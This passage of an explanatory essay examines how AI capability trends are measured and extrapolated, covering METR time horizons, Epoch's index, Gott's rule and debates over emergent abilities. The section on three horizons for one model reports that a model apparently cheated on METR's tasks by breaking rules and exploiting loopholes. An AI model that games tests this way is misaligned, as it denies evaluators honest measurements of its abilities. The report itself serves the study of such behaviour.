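where φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. With φ = 1, the formula extends the full straight line. With φ = 0, it repeats the current level. For values in between, each period adds less than the one before, and the forecast approaches a ceiling of *L* + *b* × φ/(1 − φ).

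Suppose that *L* is the logarithm of a quantity that now doubles every year. With φ = 0.9, the damped forecast after ten years is about 5.9 doublings, or growth by a factor of 58, compared with 1,024 without damping. The damped forecast eventually levels off at nine doublings, or at 49 if φ is 0.98. Damping the trend in *L* makes the quantity itself follow a Gompertz curve, a type of S-curve whose ceiling is as hard to estimate from early data as that of a logistic curve.

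The damping factor φ can also be read as the probability that a trend continues through each period. If that probability is 90% and the trend adds nothing once it has ended, the expected growth in the third period is 0.9³ × *b*, as in the formula. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie likewise treat φ as a measure of how persistent a trend is.

Much of the evidence for damping comes from the forecasting competitions of the statistician Spyros Makridakis, in which the organisers test many methods on the same series by comparing their forecasts with held-back data. Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the 1,001 series of an early competition and found it more accurate than undamped trends, particularly for forecasts further ahead. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) describes the method as a benchmark that later studies have found hard to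 beat.

They attribute this success partly to the method's flexibility. When a computer fits the method to a series, the best parameters usually reduce it to a special case, such as a forecast with no trend or one with an undamped trend. The competition results therefore show that estimating from the data how much of a trend to keep improves forecasts, not that most trends fade.

Most of the competition series also came from business and economics, where trends are often weak and short-lived. The technology data give less support for damping. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for undamped forecasts of up to 11 years to be too optimistic. Further ahead, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few of their series were long enough to test this. In the energy comparison, progress outpaced the undamped forecasts.

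### Trends that forecasters flattened too early

The solar forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* are the best-known case of too much damping. When installations grow by 25% a year, a forecast that they will stay level is too low by a factor of 3 after five years and 9 after ten. The agency presents its scenarios as what would follow from stated policies, not as predictions, so some of the error may come from governments adopting stronger policies. A reader who used the scenarios as forecasts would still have underestimated installations.

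Battery price forecasts missed by more years. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that, like the agency's own, pointed to battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years early.

The paper recommends extending the past trends instead. Battery costs have fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by 60% a year. The paper uses these trends to forecast a price of $27 in 2050. But if both trends continued unchanged until then, the price would be about 30 cents, so the forecast seems to assume that production will grow much more slowly than it has.

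Such misses are common in energy forecasting. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* finds that most models of energy and the economy have underestimated how quickly renewable technologies would spread and overestimated their costs. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

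The United Nations' fertility projections similarly missed when they repeatedly forecast that the fall in birth rates would slow. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that South Korea's rate may have levelled off recently, while those of Colombia and Chile are still falling. He charts the misses but gives no figures for their size.

A long run of wrong forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because if an agency makes the same assumption every year, ten misses may reflect one mistaken belief about what drives the trend. Forecasts can also miss in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

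### How long an unexplained trend lasts

These cases don't show how long a trend will continue when nobody understands its causes. For that situation, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a formal argument for a similar rule in 1993.

Suppose that a trend has lasted *T* years so far. Gott's argument assumes that we are observing it at a random moment of its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend ends within the next *x* years, its total life is shorter than *T* + *x*, and the share already over is greater than *T*/(*T* + *x*). The probability of this is

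P(ends within *x* years) = 1 − *T*/(*T* + *x*) = *x*/(*T* + *x*).

Alexander dates the current trend in AI to 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. He gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years, which is 2/(7 + 2). By the same formula, the chance that it ends within seven years is 7/(7 + 7), or half, so its median remaining life is seven years.

The trend's mean remaining life is infinite. The chance that the trend lasts more than *x* further years is *T*/(*T* + *x*), and the mean is the area under this curve. The chance falls so slowly that the area up to a distance *X*, which is *T* × ln(1 + *X*/*T*), grows without limit as *X* increases.

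Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but here that is true only of the median. The phrase "about as long again" also fits a distribution whose mean is seven years. If the chance of lasting more than *x* further years is (*T*/(*T* + *x*))², the mean is *T*, but the median is only 2.9 years and the chance that the process ends within two years rises to 40%.

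The prediction is also very vague. The formula's 95% range for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend runs from about two months to 273 years. Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. His argument gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell after 20, but one correct prediction with a 50% range is weak evidence for the formula.

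The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, which the formula doesn't determine. Alexander mentions the language model GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, as another possible starting point. This reduces the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 18%. The chance would be 50% for someone who thinks that a new training method started a separate trend two years ago, and about 3% for someone who sees AI as part of the growth in computing that Gordon Moore described in 1965.

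People also don't look at trends at random moments. They tend to ask how long growth will last once it has become impressive or begun to falter, and either could make the present an unusual point in the trend. In Alexander's version, a trend ends when its shape changes in any way, so the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up as well as the chance that it plateaus.

The most important objection is that forecasters usually know more than the rule assumes. Someone who meets a 90-year-old doesn't give her a 50% chance of reaching 180, because they know how long people live. Likewise, anyone who knows how many data centres companies are building, and how much more they can afford, has information that the rule doesn't use.

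## Measured trends in AI capability and how they were extended

Forecasters who extend a measured trend in AI capability mostly use one of two series. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks. Researchers estimate both from test results with a statistical model, so they must choose tasks, a curve and a scale before anyone can draw a trend line. The forecaster then chooses which years and which AI models to include.

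### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested people and AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the hardest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

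Skilled professionals with about five years of experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. These professionals were new to the particular work, so a one-hour task in METR's sense might take someone familiar with it only a few minutes. When METR timed fixes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it.

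Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task of length *t*, and β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The curve relates success to task length at one moment and does not describe growth over time.

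METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's estimate together.

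A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

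In a January 2026 note, one of the METR paper's main authors warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). He also corrected the common belief that a time horizon is how long an AI model can work independently, noting that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

### The gap between 50% and 80% success

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. At that rate, models need another 13 to 17 months to do at 80% reliability what they can already do at 50%.

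*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes this gap. If success rates had a half-life, so that each extra minute of task length reduced the chance of success by the same proportion, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32). The measured gap is wider, so models fail at short tasks more often than a half-life would predict.

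The gap is even wider for some newer models. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Part of this gap comes from the shape of the logistic curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR publishes no horizon for 99% success because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Anyone forecasting at that level of reliability has to extrapolate along the success curve as well as over time.

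### The projection for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of 167 hours, the working time in a month. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. Their central estimate for when an AI model would first reach this horizon was mid-2029. The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, while its discussion gives an 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

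Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each. Counting from o3's release gives December 2028. The fitted line gives a later date because o3 was already above it.

Large errors in the measured horizons would not move this date very far. Kwa and colleagues considered the possibility that all their measurements were off by a factor of ten. That would shift the date by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it accumulates with every doubling.

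The published ranges reflect the limited number of tasks, models and attempts, along with some choices of method, but they are calculated as if the trend will stay the same. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and actual jobs, neither of which the ranges include. They also noted that growth seemed faster in 2024 and early 2025, although they had only seven leading models from that period. If the faster trend continued, they thought AI could complete month-long tasks in 2027 or even late 2026.

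### How the starting year changes the doubling time

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced an enlarged set of 228 tasks and new estimates for 14 models. It gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend line begins. The last two columns below are calculated from these doubling times. The final column counts from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours).

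| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 5.3 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

AI would become able to complete month-long tasks in mid-2028, September 2027 or February 2027, depending on the extrapolation. All three extrapolations use the same organisation's data and the same kind of curve.

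No statistical rule determines which line to use. A longer record gives a better estimate of a steady growth rate, but if the rate has changed, the older data reflect a rate that no longer holds. The 89-day figure is based on about two years of data, and METR lists no uncertainty range for it.

The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks used as well as the years included. With the old tasks, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

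An example shows how far the forecasts diverge within a year. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. The forecast horizon for the later date is 60 minutes × 2^(346/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Fitted to | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
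| 143 days | Models from 2024 | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days | Models from 2024 and 2025 | 15 hours |
| | *Measured for Opus 4.6* | *12 hours* |

The forecast based on an 89-day doubling time comes closest to the measured value, but nobody could have made it in February 2025. METR calculated that doubling time in January 2026 from models that included GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so most of the growth the forecast appears to predict was already in the data. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues give for models from 2024 is closer to what a forecaster could have known at the time, but it would have given less than half the measured value.

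A fairer test of the January table extends its trends from Opus 4.5, the last model in its data. Opus 4.6 came 73 days later, for which the 196-day doubling time gives 6.9 hours and the 89-day doubling time gives 9.4 hours. Both are below the measured 12 hours, and the faster trend is closer. But METR's uncertainty ranges often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so the measurement is compatible with either forecast.

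### Corrections and missing long tasks

METR corrected its time-horizon estimates on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep success curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January doubling times do not.

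In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the trend was not sensitive to this kind of choice. It became sensitive later, as models approached the end of the task set. When a model fails at many long tasks, those failures show where its success rate falls below 50%. With few such failures, the estimate of that point depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on the model's results on other tasks.

Because the 50% horizon comes from a fitted logistic curve, doing better on short tasks can lower it. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it did not, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Failures at easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

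The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of them. Researchers estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR judges that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be overestimated, so correcting for the noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Medium-length tasks have also been scarce. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025.

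With so few tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four public tasks in machine-learning research. Without the public tasks, its horizon is 7.2 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at machine-learning research tasks.

The uncertainty ranges widened accordingly. Even after doubling the number of long tasks, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at between 170 and 729 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October 2026 that METR's chart had ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached the 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

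The limit also affects attempts to extend the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one line to models since 2019 and another to models since 2023. Following METR's rule, it omits models with horizons above 16 hours. This removes only high values, all from recent models, so it tends to make the fitted growth too slow. The paper also refits the trend to earlier models only and compares it with later results, a check that most projections lack.

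### Three horizons for the same model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, a form of reward hacking. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that discarding them gave 71 hours, with a wide range of 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed the data for several long tasks.

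Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A forecaster who plotted 11.3 hours would conclude that there had been no growth since February. The 89-day trend, continued from Opus 4.6, would have given about 36 hours for late June, so a forecaster who plotted 270 hours would conclude that growth had sped up sharply. The 11.3-hour and 270-hour values are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at 89 days per doubling and about two and a half years at 196 days.

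METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test, but its main finding, that METR couldn't get a reliable result, does little to promote the model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoid this by linking many benchmarks together. They assume that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

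score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% when its capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The method finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both, because those models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. The zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark. The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with larger units.

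The method describes each model with a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain and probably overestimated, because few models have scored well on them yet.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored 2.65. They extended the trend to about 4.4 in October 2028, and called this a naive forecast because it ignores what drives the trend. They wrote that the forecast could be too high if growth in computing power slows, or too low if AI systems speed up AI research.

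To make the score easier to interpret, they compared it with METR's results for the same models and found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58).

They translate the projection for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Either way, this is far more than the 167 hours that Kwa and colleagues had projected for mid-2029. The formula implies that horizons double about every four months rather than every seven, which makes a large difference over three years.

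The index also shows an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line with one bend, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Their test for accelerations isn't very reliable. In simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. But growth in METR's time horizons also seems to have sped up around 2024, a change that Ho and colleagues connect with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

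GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, allows a rough check of the naive forecast. On the published index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150, so one of the paper's units is about 23 points. The naive forecast of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, and the rate since April 2024 is about 16. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year. The naive forecast was too low because it averaged over the slower years before 2024, while the rate since April 2024 was almost exactly right.

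### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Epoch's index has risen by a roughly constant 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, while METR's time horizons have kept doubling. These trends are consistent because, in the formula that links them, adding a fixed amount to the index multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. A rise of 14 to 16 points a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 99 to 113 days, which is between METR's doubling times for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

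The following table describes one hypothetical series of models on three scales. Each year, the index gains 15 points, and the time horizon and the odds of success on a benchmark (successes divided by failures) both grow tenfold.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 1 | 115 | 10 hours | 33% |
| 2 | 130 | 100 hours | 83% |
| 3 | 145 | 1,000 hours | 98% |

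The index shows steady progress, the time horizons seem to grow explosively, and the benchmark score speeds up and then flattens out. All three measures describe the same models, so none of these shapes is the real one. A claim that AI progress is exponential, linear or levelling off is incomplete without the scale it refers to. This also applies to the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which describes horizons in minutes.

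A scale on which past growth was straight is convenient for forecasting because only the line's slope and intercept have to be estimated. But a smooth change of scale can straighten a gradual bend, so a straight trend on one scale is weak evidence that the underlying process is steady. The date when a model first reaches a given level doesn't depend on the scale, so forecasts of such dates are easier to compare.

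Even on a logarithmic scale, equal distances between time horizons may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises fairly evenly outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they used.

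They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, although its labels in minutes are inaccurate for models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people can also change the slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for the easiest problems, which would lead to underestimates of the weaker, earlier models' horizons and make growth look faster than it was.

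### A projection from ten models out of 32

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) use METR's 80% horizons to project AI capabilities to 2030. Their chart shows all 32 models in the data, but according to the supplement, they fitted the line only to the ten with "gpt" in their names. This excluded OpenAI's o1 and o3 and all of Anthropic's models, but included gpt-oss-120b, which METR does not list as state of the art.

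Using only ten of the 32 models made little difference to the estimated doubling time. It was about seven months for the ten and 6.8 months for all 32, with a range of 6.0 to 7.8. This information appears only in the supplement.

The starting year had a much larger effect. O'Neill and colleagues conclude from the seven-month doubling time that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years, though they say it is unclear whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. If horizons doubled every 131 days, as METR's 50% horizons have since 2023, they would grow about 100,000-fold in the same six years.

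Both factors refer to task length, so calling them "times as capable" treats that one scale as a measure of general capability. The formula from Ho and colleagues converts a thousandfold longer horizon to about 43 points on Epoch's index, less than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

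## From a rising score to new abilities and economic effects

Someone who correctly forecasts a capability score may still not know what new things AI will be able to do at that score, or how much this will change the economy. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation only partly answers these questions. For tasks that AI already does passably, he thinks past progress is often the best guide to the rate of improvement. Tasks that AI can't do, or does very badly, have no useful trend, so he recommends reasoning from how hard they are, judged by the resources the human brain needs for them, the available training data and the effort needed to check whether an attempt succeeded.

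Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks pure extrapolation greatly underestimates its effects. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. Ng didn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

### Four forecasts that Erdil criticises

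In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers with twenty years' experience how far their part of AI had come towards human-level ability in that time. As Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, reports, they mostly put it at 5 to 10% of the distance, without noticeable acceleration. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *n* years and keeps the same speed, it needs another

*n* × (1 − *f*)/*f* years.

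By that calculation, a field that had come 5% of the way would need another 380 years, and one that had come 10% would need another 180. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. In 2013, seven years before GPT-3 appeared, a researcher in natural language processing told him that her field had come 20% of the way, which implies another 80 years.

The answer also depends on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to 107 responses from a larger 2016 survey and got a median of 36 years from 2020, compared with 372 years for Hanson's sample. Responses from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while those from the eight researchers with at least twenty years implied 142, though eight is a very small sample. One possible reason for the gap is that progress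 had sped up, so newcomers had seen mostly fast years. Two thirds of the respondents thought progress was accelerating, which the formula doesn't account for.

Erdil also criticises *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a study of which jobs computers could take over. He quotes a passage in which a computer's abilities depend on a programmer writing rules for every contingency, an assumption that machine learning overturned. The quotation is misleading, because Frey and Osborne go on to explain that programs that learn from large datasets were already spreading to work for which nobody could write such rules. They expected that, given enough data, computers would be able to do almost any task except where particular engineering problems remained.

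They identified three such problems: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity and social intelligence. They thought all three would probably persist for another decade or two. They saw the main obstacle to creativity as stating human values clearly enough to put them into a program. Image generators and language models avoided this obstacle by learning from examples of human work. The forecast about physical work was more accurate, since Erdil himself wrote in 2025 that AI systems would do very poorly on a good robotics benchmark.

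Frey and Osborne had therefore done much of what Erdil recommends by asking what made each task difficult, but they still misjudged creativity. Their example counts against reasoning from difficulty as well as against extrapolation. In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they recall that they had expected the limits to hold "in the absence of major unforeseen leaps". That exception makes the forecast hard to prove wrong unless someone says beforehand what counts as a leap.

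The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI systems as "prediction machines" in their 2018 book of that name. They expected prediction to become cheap and to be used in surprising new places. Erdil regards this as another extrapolation, from the systems of 2012 to 2019, that generative AI overturned. Their description of the method is more accurate than he allows, because language models do learn by predicting text. But readers couldn't tell from it that a sufficiently good predictor of text could write essays and working programs.

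His most recent example is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. An earlier draft gave 0.71%. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks affected by the average saving on each:

- Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks.
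- AI saves 30% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is about half of their total cost, so the saving is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%.
- The productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%.

Erdil gets 0.8% from the same inputs because he converts the 15% cost saving into a 17.6% gain in productivity (1/0.85). He accepts the result as reasonable for "LLMs, but better", his term for improved versions of today's large language models. But he objects that the first step holds the range of tasks nearly fixed for ten years. The result is proportional to every input, so if AI could affect 60% of tasks and firms automated 70% of those, the same savings would give 6.3%. The 23% input is also doubtful because it comes from a study of computer vision.

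The economist Tyler Cowen points out in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that the draft's figure is only 0.07% a year. He would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible. The ten years aren't over, so nobody can yet say whose estimate is closer.

### The assumptions behind a 10% chance by 2030

Erdil's alternative also produces a number, an estimate of how much computation it would take to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He argues that developers can already match the brain's estimated computation and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but lack an equally good algorithm.

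His upper limit is 10^45 operations, a physical bound on the useful computation that evolution could have performed. His lower limit is the computation people have already spent, which he puts at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations. He assumes that the required amount is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between the limits, and that the total spent will grow about a thousandfold, or by three powers of ten, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, the chance of finding the algorithm in that time is

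3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

Moderate changes to the numbers have little effect on the result. Starting from 10^26 gives 8%, growth of a hundredfold gives 7%, and an upper limit of 10^40 gives 15%, all after halving. The assumption that each power of ten is equally likely matters far more. The probability before any discount should be close to 100% for someone who believes researchers are within a factor of a thousand of the answer, and almost zero for someone who believes the search needs at least 10^40 operations. Erdil chose equal weights because he saw no simple way to narrow the range, so the 10% mainly reflects his uncertainty.

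The calculation also treats all the computation used for AI as a search for better algorithms, although much of it goes into training and running models with known algorithms. The thousandfold growth is itself an extrapolation, roughly equal to five years of fourfold annual growth, the lower end of RAND's range for training compute.

Erdil considers 10% too low, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation and spread the cost of training over many copies of a model. He doesn't estimate how much this adds, and he offers little evidence that such reasoning has worked before. His best-known example is inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which is still in the future.

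One of his claims is easier to test. He expects AI to reach human level in scientific reasoning before it does in movement and perception, because evolution gave people very efficient algorithms for those. An influential study of which jobs language models can affect had treated scientific skill as a reason to expect a task to be hard to automate.

### A straight line from near zero

Erdil's warning about tasks that AI can barely do applies well to ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. AI systems scored about 1% in March 2025 and 3% in May. A straight line through these scores rises by one percentage point a month and reaches 12% in February 2026, but the verified score that month was 84.6%. The three scores come from different systems and settings, so they don't show the progress of a single model or method.

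Other curves through the same two points give very different forecasts. Exponential growth, with the score tripling every two months, would have taken it above 400%, which is impossible. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, on which the odds of success grow by a constant factor, gives a forecast of 83%.

This is almost exactly right, but mostly by luck. The same method would have forecast 99% from a March score of 0.5%, and 43% from a score of 1.5%. Near zero, a score depends on a handful of solved puzzles, so it can't determine a growth rate, and a forecaster in May 2025 could have ruled out very little.

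### Why success can rise suddenly

A task with many steps can produce this kind of jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the task needs *L* correct steps in a row, the chance of success is

*P* = *p*^*L*.

On a 100-step task, 90% accuracy per step gives a success rate of about 0.003%, and 99% accuracy gives 37%. In the following hypothetical example, a model's error rate per step halves each year.

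| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 28% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 73% |

A straight line through the first two success rates would reach only 3% in year 5. The forecaster would do much better by extrapolating the error rate per step and then applying the formula. This requires knowing the number of steps and scoring each one separately, which is rarely possible for a task like managing a project.

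In year 0, the model would need about 38,000 attempts, on average, to succeed once. On a test with a few hundred problems, it would almost certainly score zero, the same as a model that is making no progress.

Real errors aren't independent. A model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. But one misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step. The formula shows that a jump can happen without any sudden change in the model, but it doesn't show that every jump happens this way.

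### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such jumps after Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, and the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

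Another of their examples, the Word in Context benchmark, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance in the standard setup. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training compute. The developers had reasoned about why the task was hard, as Erdil recommends, but suspected the wrong cause.

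The main reply was *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* digits right with probability of about *p*^*L*, which can jump while *p* rises smoothly. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. When they kept the strict score but used many more test problems, even the smaller models scored above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

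Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct answer, fell even while the scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't use the loss to predict the size at which a model would start to succeed.

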